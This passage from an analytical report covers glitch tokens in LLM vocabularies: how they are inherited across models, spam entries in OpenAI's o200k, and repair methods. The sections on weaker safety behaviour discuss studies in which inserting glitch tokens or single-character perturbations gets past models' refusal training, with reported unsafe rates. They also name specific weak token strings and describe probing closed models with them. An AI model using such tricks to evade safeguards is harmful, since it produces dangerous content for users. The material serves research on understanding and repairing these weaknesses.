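Developers continued to borrow from GPT-4's vocabulary at least into 2025. Qwen3 uses the same vocabulary as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. *The African Language Tax* (2026) puts this vocabulary at about 151,000 entries, which matches the size of the extended GPT-4 list that Land and Bartolo found in Qwen1.5.

Alibaba has since moved to a larger vocabulary. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counted 248,044 entries in the tokenizer of Qwen3.6. The size doesn't show whether Alibaba extended GPT-4's list further or built a new vocabulary. The tokenizer file is public, so searching it for rare strings from GPT-4's list would be a quick first check.

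OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use their own vocabularies. OpenAI introduced o200k with GPT-4o in 2024 and has kept it for later models, including GPT-5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that its open models use a version of o200k extended to 201,088 entries to support their conversation format. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144 entries. Anthropic's vocabularies are harder to examine because Land and Bartolo could find a usable one only for Claude 2.

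Tang and colleagues sort the ten models they tested into six tokenizer families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, GLM and DeepSeek. Tokenizers in different families can still share entries inherited from the same vocabulary. Llama 3 and Qwen3, for example, would count as separate families under this scheme, though both extend GPT-4's vocabulary.

The best-documented cases of one company borrowing another's vocabulary involve open models released between 2021 and 2025. The release of gpt-oss may extend this pattern, because developers who continue training it will normally keep its o200k vocabulary.

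### The same entries, different counts

Two models with the same vocabulary have the same potentially undertrained tokens, but the number that are actually undertrained can differ a great deal. The table shows Land and Bartolo's confirmed counts for three vocabularies.

| Original vocabulary | Model | Developer | Confirmed undertrained | Share of the model's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | OpenAI | 49 | 0.10% |
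| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Microsoft | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | EleutherAI | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | EleutherAI | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | Allen Institute | 178 | 0.35% |
| cl100k, modified | StableLM2 12B | Stability AI | 138 | 0.14% |
| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 8B | Meta | 556 | 0.43% |
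| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 70B | Meta | 462 | 0.36% |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 32B | Alibaba | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 72B Chat | Alibaba | 2,047 | 1.3% |

In the first two groups, models from the organisation that made the tokenizer have the lowest counts, and models from organisations that borrowed it have higher ones, as expected from the mismatch in training text. The third group is harder to interpret because the totals for Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 combine inherited entries with those the developers added.

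Some undertrained tokens appear in models from several companies. Land and Bartolo confirmed " ForCanBeConverted", apparently a piece of a longer label in program code, as undertrained in StableLM2, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 72B. If each model's undertrained tokens were a random selection from its vocabulary, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.01, so even one shared entry is unlikely to be a coincidence. Land and Bartolo also list "$PostalCodesNL" for both Qwen1.5 32B and Llama 3 70B, and "FFIRMED" for GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo. However, they chose these examples by hand, partly for their similarity across models, so the lists don't show what proportion of undertrained tokens recurs.

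The vocabulary itself partly explains why the same tokens are undertrained in different models. The splitting rule for cl100k allows a chunk to begin with a space, a tab or a single punctuation mark. This produced tokens such as "$PostalCodesNL", which the tokenizer uses only when the dollar sign comes directly before the name. If a space comes before the name instead, it becomes different tokens. Land and Bartolo think this narrow condition, together with the obscure content, left such tokens severely undertrained across models. Fragments such as "FFIRMED" are also rare whatever text the developer uses.

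Whether other entries become glitch tokens depends more on the training text. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. A developer who borrows a vocabulary therefore inherits a set of possible glitch tokens, and the developer's own data largely determines which of them the model fails to learn.

Training text can't explain every difference, though. The two Llama 3 models come from the same company and presumably learned from much the same data, yet the larger has 17% fewer confirmed tokens. In Tang and colleagues' looser test, the 70B version of Llama 3.1 had 28% fewer glitch tokens than the 8B version (15,878 against 22,026). Three Qwen models from 2026 that share a vocabulary had between 29,451 and 35,261 glitch tokens.

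These totals don't show how many entries two models both fail on. If the two Llama models' failures were independent, both would fail on about 2,700 of the same entries by chance. To establish a shared weakness, researchers need to compare the lists entry by entry and find a larger overlap than that.

### Using an open model to test a closed one

If outsiders know that a closed model uses the same vocabulary as an open one, they can look for weak tokens in the closed model without access to its weights. They rank the open model's tokens by how suspicious they look, then ask the closed model to repeat the most suspicious ones.

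Land and Bartolo tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with candidate glitch tokens from Llama 3, StableLM2 and Qwen1.5, open models that use cl100k. The candidates included " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL", "useRalative" and " typingsJapgolly". All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some wrote a different string and then couldn't tell it apart from the original, while others fell into endless repetition. Examining the open models had thus revealed weaknesses in another developer's models.

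The same method can help trace a closed model's origins. A leaked early version of Mistral's "medium" model suggested that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2 70B. Land and Bartolo found that the commercial model couldn't repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2, which is consistent with that origin. Mistral's "large" model instead failed on strings typical of the company's own open models. It also occasionally wrote internal control markers that later appeared in the published tokenizer of another Mistral model.

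This evidence is weaker than inspecting the vocabulary directly. The closed model could fail on a string for another reason, and a model that handles the string correctly may still share the vocabulary but have had enough training on that string.

### Chinese spam in OpenAI's newer vocabulary

With o200k, OpenAI doubled the size of its vocabulary and greatly improved its coverage of languages other than English. Hindi sentences need 1.59 times as many tokens as English ones in GPT-4o, compared with 4.83 times in GPT-4. But the new vocabulary also includes hundreds of phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

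Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed GlitchProber, had a panel of experts label every entry with more than two Chinese characters in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. The panel classed 773 of these roughly 1,660 entries, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of the 773, 459 relate to online gambling and 219 to adult content. The rest include phrases about games and online video, and fragments such as "leave something for the master". The panel's definition of pollution is broad, covering undesirable, uncommon and useless phrases, but gambling and adult content alone account for 41% of the entries labelled.

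For other vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues used a language model trained on the panel's labels, supplemented by web searches. The comparison is therefore inexact, but the differences are large.

| Vocabulary | Polluted entries | Share of long Chinese entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.3% |
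| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the absence of polluted entries in GPT-4's vocabulary may indicate a clean training corpus. But Llama 3 has only about 104 long Chinese entries, including those inherited from GPT-4, so GPT-4 can't have many more, and few entries could have been spam in the first place. Since GPT-4 has no polluted entries, those in Qwen and Llama 3 must come from the additions that Alibaba and Meta made. MiniCPM, a Chinese family of small models, matches Llama 3 in every category, which suggests that the version tested uses Llama 3's vocabulary.

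Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's models to repeat and explain both the polluted entries and ordinary Chinese ones. A repetition counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the explanations. The table shows the percentage correct for some of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Repeating ordinary entries | Repeating polluted entries | Explaining ordinary entries | Explaining polluted entries |
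|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | cl100k | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | o200k | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | o200k | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | o200k | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |
| o4-mini | o200k | 92.6 | 36.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful control because its tokenizer splits the same phrases into several smaller tokens. It was also worse at explaining the polluted phrases, by 14 percentage points, so some of the difficulty comes from their obscurity. But GPT-4o was worse by 44 points, and GPT-4 Turbo repeated all the phrases without trouble. Most of the extra failures therefore seem to come from turning each phrase into a single token. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out about a year after GPT-4o and still had the problem.

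Some problem tokens in o200k come from sources other than spam. Land and Bartolo found that the rare character 頃 seemed to make GPT-4o end its answer. The vocabulary also contains fragments of English words in capitals, such as "CHANTABILITY" from "MERCHANTABILITY", a standard word in software licences. When asked to spell "CHANTABILITY", GPT-4o produced "Chanceability".

### How the spam got there

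Frequent repetition is enough for BPE to create these tokens, and Chinese web pages contain plenty of it. Zhang and colleagues found a news page in the public corpus mC4 that had ordinary text in the middle but spam at the top and bottom. The name of one lottery game appeared on the page 67 times.

They also estimated how common the spam was in OpenAI's text. More frequent tokens get lower numbers, so they used the number of one token, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, to estimate that related pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese text. To check this, they mixed that share of such pages into a public corpus and trained a tokenizer on it. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in OpenAI's tokenizer, 185,946. This makes the estimate plausible, but other mixtures of text might produce the same result.

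Their most striking claim is that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". This seems to be mostly an effect of length. The two tokens' numbers differ by only 1.4%, which under their method implies similar frequencies. But their formula multiplies each token's frequency by its size in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5.

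The estimate also describes the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues treat that text as GPT-4o's training data, though the two may differ. They acknowledge that they can't verify the result.

Companies can also acquire this kind of vocabulary without copying OpenAI's. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) ran BPE on public collections of Chinese web text and got similar tokens, including phrases for free adult videos and a Macau lottery draw. Many of the paper's examples appear in only one of the 11 samples it compares, though they were selected for that reason. Separately trained tokenizers may therefore contain the same type of junk but not the same strings.

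### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 let researchers study how a model represents o200k's entries internally. The following month Lennart Finke, who writes as fi-le, used gpt-oss's embeddings to choose strings for testing GPT-5. One was "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population". When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat it, it answered with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language, that apparently means "people". GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to reproduce it.

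Finke then took the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings in gpt-oss, most of them from spam, and asked five models to translate each one and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. The published results cover 49 entries:

- GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for 18 entries and failed all four times for 19.
- The larger gpt-oss model was always right on 10 entries and always wrong on just over half.
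- Eleven entries defeated GPT-5, its two smaller versions and both gpt-oss models on every attempt.

GPT-5 always got 19 entries wrong, and the larger gpt-oss model always got 15 of those wrong too. The two models share a vocabulary, but the same company also trained both and may have used some of the same text, so this overlap is weaker evidence about whether models from different companies that share a vocabulary would fail on the same entries.

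As a control, Finke gave the same strings to Anthropic's Claude 4, which always answered correctly, so GPT-5's failures aren't simply due to obscure Chinese. Claude presumably receives the strings as different tokens, but its training may also differ. GPT-4 Turbo is the better control for the effect of the vocabulary because it comes from the same company as the models that failed.

The spam tokens have surprisingly long embeddings, with lengths around 200, not far below the maximum of 247 for common English words such as " accordingly" and " code". If OpenAI had removed the spam before training, these embeddings should be very short, like the group of about 936 that Finke found with lengths around 2, which are mainly for reserved entries and bytes that valid text never uses.

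OpenAI's model card lists 1.16 billion parameters for gpt-oss's input and output embeddings together. That is about twice the 579 million in one table with 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, so the model has separate input and output tables. The input rows of tokens absent from training don't grow, and if the output rows of absent tokens had grown, the rows for the impossible bytes should have grown too. In either table, the long rows for the spam tokens suggest that these tokens occurred in gpt-oss's training text.

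This counts against the guess that OpenAI cleaned out all the spam after making the tokenizer, at least for gpt-oss. It also casts doubt on Finke's inference from the failed translations that the strings were probably absent from training, but the test used only tokens with long embeddings. A phrase may appear many times in training without the model learning what it means, if it always appears in lists of similar phrases.

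Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the spam appeared in the first, broad stage of training but not in the later stages that teach the models to answer questions. This would also explain why the models often respond to one polluted entry with another. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of similar vocabulary in a small Qwen2.5 model, along some of the strongest directions in its output embeddings. It attributes them to over-representation in the training text, the opposite of what causes classic glitch tokens.

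Finke found that the phrases OpenAI's models recognised tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Some of the results were spam and others were lists of words for moderators to block. The correlation only hints that the phrases may have entered the training data through GitHub, because a phrase with many results there is probably common elsewhere too.

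## Errors and unsafe outputs, within and across tokenizers

In most of the tests described so far, a model had to repeat, spell or translate a string by itself, which few users need. A glitch token does more harm if it makes a model misinterpret a product name, corrupt a line of code or answer a request it should refuse. Tang and colleagues tested for such failures in 2026. They also claim that glitch tokens weaken safety across models with different tokenizers, which would extend the problem well beyond a few shared vocabularies.

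### When a task depends on the token

*GlitchPatch* gives the example of "fortawesome", which the tokenizer encodes as a glitch token. When Tang and colleagues asked a model about it, the model described a game about building forts, so it had evidently connected the token with forts rather than answering at random. With a space added, "fort awesome" becomes ordinary tokens, and the model correctly described an icon library. The space changes the text as well as the tokens, but the model also gave a relevant answer to the original spelling once Tang and colleagues had replaced the glitch token with smaller ones. The error therefore came from the token, not the missing space.

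Li and colleagues gave a similar example in 2024 from the older model text-davinci-003. The model answered a question about the game studio Nitrome sensibly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". Deleting one space from the question produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model answered incorrectly.

To measure how often such errors occur, Tang and colleagues randomly drew 2,000 glitch tokens from the list for each of five models and used every token in three tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about something whose name contained the token, and GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, judged whether the answer was relevant. In the second, the model had to copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly. In the third, it completed code in which the token was the name of a variable or function.

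The table shows the percentage of correct results. The last column gives the share of each model's full list of glitch tokens that the model could repeat when the token stood alone.

| Model | Question about a name | Copying a sentence | Completing code | Repeating the token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | 36.7 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | 45.2 | 56.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.8 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 42.7 |
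| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.4 | 33.3 | 45.6 | 51.4 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 45.8 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 40.3 |
| Average | 43.7 | 39.5 | 52.6 | 44.4 |

Average accuracy over the three tasks was 45.2%, and 70.7% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. By model, this share ranged from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. The failures were concentrated in the same tokens, and tokens that failed at least one task failed 2.3 of the three on average. If failures in the three tasks were unrelated, about 91% of the tokens would have failed at least one. This concentration is what one would expect if the token itself causes most of the failures.

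The remaining 29% caused no failure in any task. Many of these tokens may have been listed only because the model miscounted their letters, though Tang and colleagues don't break the results down this way.

They also don't report how the models did on the same tasks with ordinary tokens, so the error rates include mistakes that have nothing to do with glitch tokens. For example, a model may know nothing about an obscure name, however the tokenizer splits it. In the copying test, one mistake anywhere in the sentence counts as a failure. Mistral and Gemma, which had the most trouble copying sentences, could repeat about half of their glitch tokens alone but copied only about a third of the sentences correctly. Mistakes on other words in the sentences could explain some of that difference.

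### How often this matters in ordinary text

The 70.7% applies to tasks that Tang and colleagues built around glitch tokens. Many of the tokens are fragments such as "rastructure", which the tokenizer rarely produces because "Infrastructure" has its own entry. How often users would run into a problem also depends on how often glitch tokens appear in text not written to include them.

Tang and colleagues ran ten models on four standard benchmarks and found that only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. The share was 0.6% in a set of school mathematics problems and 7.6% in a set of programming exercises, so programmers are probably more exposed than most users.

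Glitch tokens seldom changed the result even when they were present. In 489 cases, Tang and colleagues could replace the glitch token with smaller tokens that spelled the same text. Doing so corrected five wrong answers, made two right answers wrong, and left the other 482 results unchanged. A benchmark question usually has enough other words to make its meaning clear, and the answer rarely requires writing out the glitch token's text.

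Glitch tokens also seem to have little effect on how models handle the surrounding words. In another test, three models read sentences containing a glitch token and answered questions about the other words. They got 87% to 92% right, and replacing the token changed their accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. On this evidence, a typical user would rarely notice glitch tokens. The exception is someone whose work depends on one particular string, such as a customer code that a program has to copy from an email into a database.

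### Weaker safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens can easily bypass this training and lead to unsafe outputs. The models they evaluated had an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before they applied their repair method. They informed nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

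In a further safety test for *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. Each request contained one glitch token drawn at random from that model's list. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of its requests, Qwen3.8 27B to 22.1% and Llama 3.1 70B to 17.3%, an average of 23.4%.

A model may answer some harmful requests without any glitch token, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often these three did. The repair results partly fill this gap, because the repair changes only the tokens and not the text of the request. With the repair, the average fell to 6.1%, so most of the unsafe answers depended on how the tokenizer split the string, and the odd wording of the request can't explain them.

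Severe undertraining can't be the main explanation either, at least for Mistral. Land and Bartolo tested 640 candidate tokens in Mistral 7B and confirmed that 53 were undertrained. That is less than 1% of the 6,240 glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues drew from. Even if all 640 candidates were undertrained and produced an unsafe answer every time, they would account for only about a third of the unsafe answers. (The two groups tested different versions of the model, but the versions are unlikely to differ that much.) Many tokens that Mistral had learned to some extent must also have weakened its refusals.

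*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that very common tokens can weaken refusals, and that an engineer could cause this by accident through a small formatting mistake. Its proposed explanation is that models learn from the contexts in which a token usually appears, and some contexts make a harmful answer more likely. *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, which tested prompts in five languages, starts from the observation that emojis can also trigger toxic output. Glitch tokens are therefore one of several things that can interfere with refusals, and some of the others are among the best-trained tokens in the vocabulary.

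### Why one study reports 96% and the other 23%

*GlitchPatch* describes its safety test as following the earlier one, but the two averages are far apart. The 96.36% average comes from the abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, which gives no details of the tokens, the requests or the judge. Without those details, the gap can't be traced to one cause, but it's possible to work out which differences could be large enough to explain it.

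The choice of tokens could greatly affect the unsafe rate. The *GlitchPatch* sample includes tokens that failed only at counting, up to 29% of a model's list, but removing these mild cases wouldn't close the gap between 23% and 96%. Even if 30% of the sample had no effect, the rate for the rest would be only about 33%. To reach 96% by selection alone, researchers would have to pick roughly the most harmful quarter of the tokens. They might do this if they first looked for tokens that produced unsafe answers and then measured the unsafe rate on the same tokens.

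The requests and the number of attempts could matter just as much. *GlitchPatch* counts a single answer to each request. Some safety studies count a request as unsafe if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives much higher figures. If each attempt had a 23.4% chance of an unsafe answer, independent of the others, a request would have about a 96% chance of at least one unsafe answer after 12 attempts. The abstract also mentions "straightforward exploitation methods", which may mean requests designed to take advantage of the tokens. These could be more effective than inserting a random token.

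*GlitchPatch* used GPT-5.6-Terra with a fixed set of instructions to judge whether outputs were unsafe. On 100 outputs, this judge agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time. A judge that counts every answer other than a refusal as unsafe would label more outputs unsafe, particularly with tokens that make a model incoherent.

Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, part of the documentation for an open-source software project, shows how much the scoring method can inflate the unsafe rate. It covers 22 anomalous tokens in small Qwen models. Twenty of them prevented a refusal when included in harmful requests, but the models then wrote a jumble of words from many languages, with no usable content. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe would give a rate of 91%, while counting only harmful information would give a rate near zero. This is weak evidence about larger models, and the *GlitchPatch*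 results suggest that incoherent output doesn't fully explain high unsafe rates, since the *GlitchPatch* judge usually agreed with people.

The studies also used different models. The one repair method they shared left an unsafe rate of 2.87% in the earlier study and 8.8% in the later one. If the later test were simply an easier version of the earlier one, the rate after repair should have been lower too.

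The 23.4% figure is the better documented estimate of the chance that a random glitch token will get a model to comply with a harmful request, though it covers only three open models. The 96.36% figure may be accurate for the tokens and methods behind it, but it doesn't apply to glitch tokens chosen at random.

### What could transfer between tokenizers

According to the abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, glitch tokens also show "cross-model transferability". Tang and colleagues report safety risks across model families and tokenizers, in commercial models, and in moderation systems, separate programs that check text for harmful content.

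Only the text of a glitch token can transfer from one model to another with a different vocabulary, because the second model's tokenizer will usually split that text into several ordinary tokens. If the second model gives an unsafe answer, the token's weak embedding in the original model can't be the cause.

The abstract doesn't name the strings or the receiving models, and it gives no transfer rates. It also doesn't mention a comparison with ordinary rare strings, which is the most important control. *GlitchPatch* doesn't provide evidence of transfer, because its safety test used each model's own glitch tokens. The disclosure to nine providers shows that the group considered all nine affected, but a provider could be affected by its own glitch tokens without any transfer from another company's model.

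If the same strings do cause failures in models with different tokenizers, there are at least three possible reasons. The two vocabularies may contain the same weak entry, either because one developer copied it or because both built their vocabularies from the same web pages. The string may be so unusual that it disturbs any model, however the tokenizer cuts it. Or the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training text. These explanations lead to different predictions:

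| Explanation | Is the string one token in both models? | Would other rare strings have the same effect? | Would smaller tokens solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak entry in both vocabularies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unusual text disturbs any model | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Similar training text taught the same mistake | Not necessarily | No | Probably not |

A proper test would also include the harmful requests without any added string, because the string contributes nothing when the second model would answer the request anyway.

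Most evidence so far suggests that unusual text alone is not enough to cause these failures. GPT-J copied every nonsense string that Rumbelow and Watkins gave it, GPT-4 Turbo repeated all the spam phrases that later OpenAI models mangled, and Claude 4 correctly translated the ones that GPT-5 failed on. But these tests cover only reading and copying, and a model might copy a strange string perfectly while becoming less likely to refuse unsafe requests. *GlitchPatch* provides more direct evidence about refusals. When models received its strange strings as mostly ordinary tokens, they usually gave safe answers, with an unsafe rate of 6.1%. However, Tang and colleagues drew those strings from each model's own vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence about strings from another company's model.

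### DeepSeek-V3's own glitch tokens

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company, is a useful case because Tang and colleagues place its developer's tokenizers in a family of their own. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, which Willison (2025) noted is similar to Llama 3's. If separately built vocabularies tend to pick up the same junk text from the web, DeepSeek's glitch tokens should resemble those known from other models.

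In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* removed the vocabulary entries with nonstandard characters, including almost all the Chinese ones, leaving 70,698 entries. It asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each one, using two slightly different prompts. The failures were then sorted by hand, setting aside trivial changes in spacing and refusals to repeat slurs.

Many of the remaining tokens were word fragments. DeepSeek-V3 read "etheless" as "nonetheless", "reeNode" as "TreeNode" and "ruptedException" as "interruptedException". Others came from program code or websites. For " everydaycalculation", the model usually wrote the names of other tools for teaching mathematics, such as "VisualFractions". As with "fortawesome", its output was related to the token's subject but didn't reproduce the string.

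A few tokens carried almost no information. The model read " Nameeee" as an arrow, an emoji or an acronym with an M in it. Its answers to "Who is John Nameeee?" included John McCain and John the Baptist, so it was filling the gap from the context. The model treated some tokens as blanks, replacing them with any plausible word, nothing, or a copy of the previous word. The author guessed that these strings hardly ever occurred in the model's training text, perhaps because DeepSeek had built the tokenizer from different data.

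There were also roughly a hundred non-English glitch tokens, mostly from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. One, " kasarangang", means "moderate". DeepSeek-V3 often answered with "temperature" or "°C", and the author thinks this is because the word frequently describes temperatures on the Cebuano Wikipedia.

These tokens have much the same origins as those in OpenAI's vocabularies, namely fragments, labels from code, and text that repeats a phrase many times, but the strings are mostly different. For example, the DeepSeek glitch tokens that the post lists include none of the Reddit usernames from GPT-2's vocabulary. This matches the Chinese spam study described earlier, in which separate samples of web text produced similar junk but often different phrases.

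Fragments are the most likely exception. "etheless" is left over from common English words that occur in every large collection of English text, so BPE could easily create the same fragment independently in several vocabularies. " practition" appears in three of OpenAI's vocabularies, which suggests that this can happen. A name such as " everydaycalculation" is less likely to recur, because it depends on how many pages a developer collected from one site. Any glitch tokens that unrelated vocabularies share by coincidence are therefore likely to be the milder sort that a model completes into a familiar word.

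The post doesn't settle the matter, because its author didn't try the strings on other companies' models. DeepSeek's r1, which the post also covers, shares V3's glitch tokens, but it inherited them because DeepSeek built r1 on V3. That overlap therefore doesn't show whether they transfer to other companies' models. Anyone could extend the comparison by searching other public vocabularies for the DeepSeek strings, then asking each model to repeat both the strings that match an entry and those that don't.

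A commenter suggested that DeepSeek's training method might also contribute. The model learns to predict two tokens ahead as well as one, and a fragment like "reeNode" nearly always comes second in a pair. The model may therefore rely on the two-ahead prediction for such fragments and have trouble starting an answer with them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would apply only to models trained the same way.

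The author also found that DeepSeek can fall into endless repetition when there are no glitch tokens in the conversation, so repetition alone doesn't show that a glitch token was involved. This bears on Tang and colleagues' claim that glitch tokens persist in current models, for which they cite a user's report of GPT-6 endlessly repeating a token.

### The seahorse emoji

Models from different developers can fail on the same input even when it contains no glitch token. On 6 September 2025, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a user on X posted an exchange in which ChatGPT couldn't understand that there is no seahorse emoji. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* lists Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as affected too. The three developers use different vocabularies, and the question contains only ordinary words.

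*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who offers two possible reasons for the models' false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember one, so the models may have picked up the belief from their training text. Or the models may have generalised from the emojis for many other sea animals, as people could too. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

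A false belief that a seahorse emoji exists would explain a wrong "yes", but not why ChatGPT became so confused. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang that depends on the output embeddings. To write a word, a model has to produce an internal vector that gives a high score to that word's token. For a seahorse emoji, it produces something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches this combination, but the softmax still divides the probability among the tokens that exist, so the model would write something nearby, probably another emoji. The model then reads the wrong emoji as part of its input and may try to correct itself, but fail again in the same way.

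Unlike a glitch token, which is a vocabulary entry that the model can't use properly, this emoji has no entry at all, even though the model represents it clearly. A better-trained embedding table wouldn't help, because the emoji isn't in Unicode, the standard list of characters on which all these vocabularies depend.

Both of Vogel's explanations involve similar training text. The models may have copied a human mistake, or they may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from a list of real emojis. Comparing the seahorse with other animals that have no emoji might show which explanation is right. If the models make the error only for animals that people also misremember as having one, the human mistake is the more likely source.

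The seahorse error involves a false belief about one fact, so it doesn't show that glitch strings transfer or that similar training text weakens refusals. It does show that a failure shared by several companies' models need not come from their tokens. A useful test of the safety claim in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* would compare two ways of splitting the same string into tokens for the receiving model. If the model still gave unsafe answers when it received only well-trained tokens, the cause would have to be the text or what the model had learned about it.

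## Repairing and preventing glitch tokens

If a model can't use a vocabulary entry, the simplest repair seems to be stopping the tokenizer from producing it. The model would then receive the same text as smaller tokens, which it has probably learned better. Sennrich and colleagues suggested a similar repair in 2015, undoing the merge that produces fragments such as "safeguar".

### Why deleting the merge rule fails

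In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B. They deleted the merge rule behind every token the model failed to repeat, spell or count, kept the other rules, and retested the whole vocabulary.

In Llama, this fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones. Because Llama has nearly five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, it repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, raising the share of glitch tokens from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen, the share rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

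The new failures involve longer tokens that BPE can no longer build because they depend on the deleted merges. Without the rule for "rastructure", Qwen's tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model, which had handled the single token correctly, fails on the pieces.

Tang and colleagues also tried deleting more rules, first those for the two halves of each glitch token, and then those for the halves of those halves. Qwen's fix rate rose from 40.7% to 44.2% and then fell to 38.6%, while Llama's fell and then rose. The number of broken tokens increased at every step in both models.

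The damage disappears if the tokenizer keeps all its rules and a program replaces only the glitch tokens in its output. But when Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with the two pieces that BPE had merged to form it, they fixed only 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in three models, so a good repair evidently has to split different tokens in different ways.

### Repairs inside the model

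Three other methods leave the tokenizer unchanged and alter how the model processes a glitch token. Zhang and colleagues designed GlitchProber to both detect and repair glitch tokens. It repairs them by adjusting activations, the values that a model's neurons take while it reads a prompt. The program first runs a sample of normal tokens and finds the neurons that are active for more than 99% of them and those that are never active. When a glitch token appears, it adds a set amount to the values of the first group and divides the values of the second by a set factor. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changing the layers nearest the output made the results worse.

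Zhang and colleagues report that this method repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models. Their program calculates two adjustments in advance and applies the same two to every glitch token, so the correction contains no information about which string the user typed. The correction can probably help only if the embedding still identifies the string and the error arises later.

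Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It edits a glitch token's embedding without any training. The version they later compared with GlitchPatch mixes the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours in varying proportions, and keeps the result only if the model then behaves correctly. The model runs at its usual speed because it only has to look up the edited row. Neighbouring tokens may supply a suitable meaning, but their spellings differ from the glitch token's, which could limit how well the model copies the string. If the embeddings are tied, the edit also changes how the model scores the token as output.

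Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trained module to the later layers. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a model cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*:

*W*′ = *W* + *λ* (*α*/*r*) *AB*

Here *r* is the dimension that *A* and *B* share, and *α* sets the strength of the change. Fan and colleagues set both to 4, which adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameter count. The gate *λ* is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model processes all other prompts exactly as before.

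The module is trained on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers. Its reported average repair rate on five models is 86.88%, compared with 50.08% for GlitchProber. But the module appears to have been tested on the same tokens and prompt wording used to train it, so it may partly have memorised the answers. The repair rate therefore doesn't show how well the module handles the tokens in other prompts.

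### Choosing a replacement for each token

GlitchPatch doesn't change the model at all. It replaces a glitch token's number with the numbers of other tokens that spell exactly the same bytes. To find a replacement, the program works through four steps for each glitch token:

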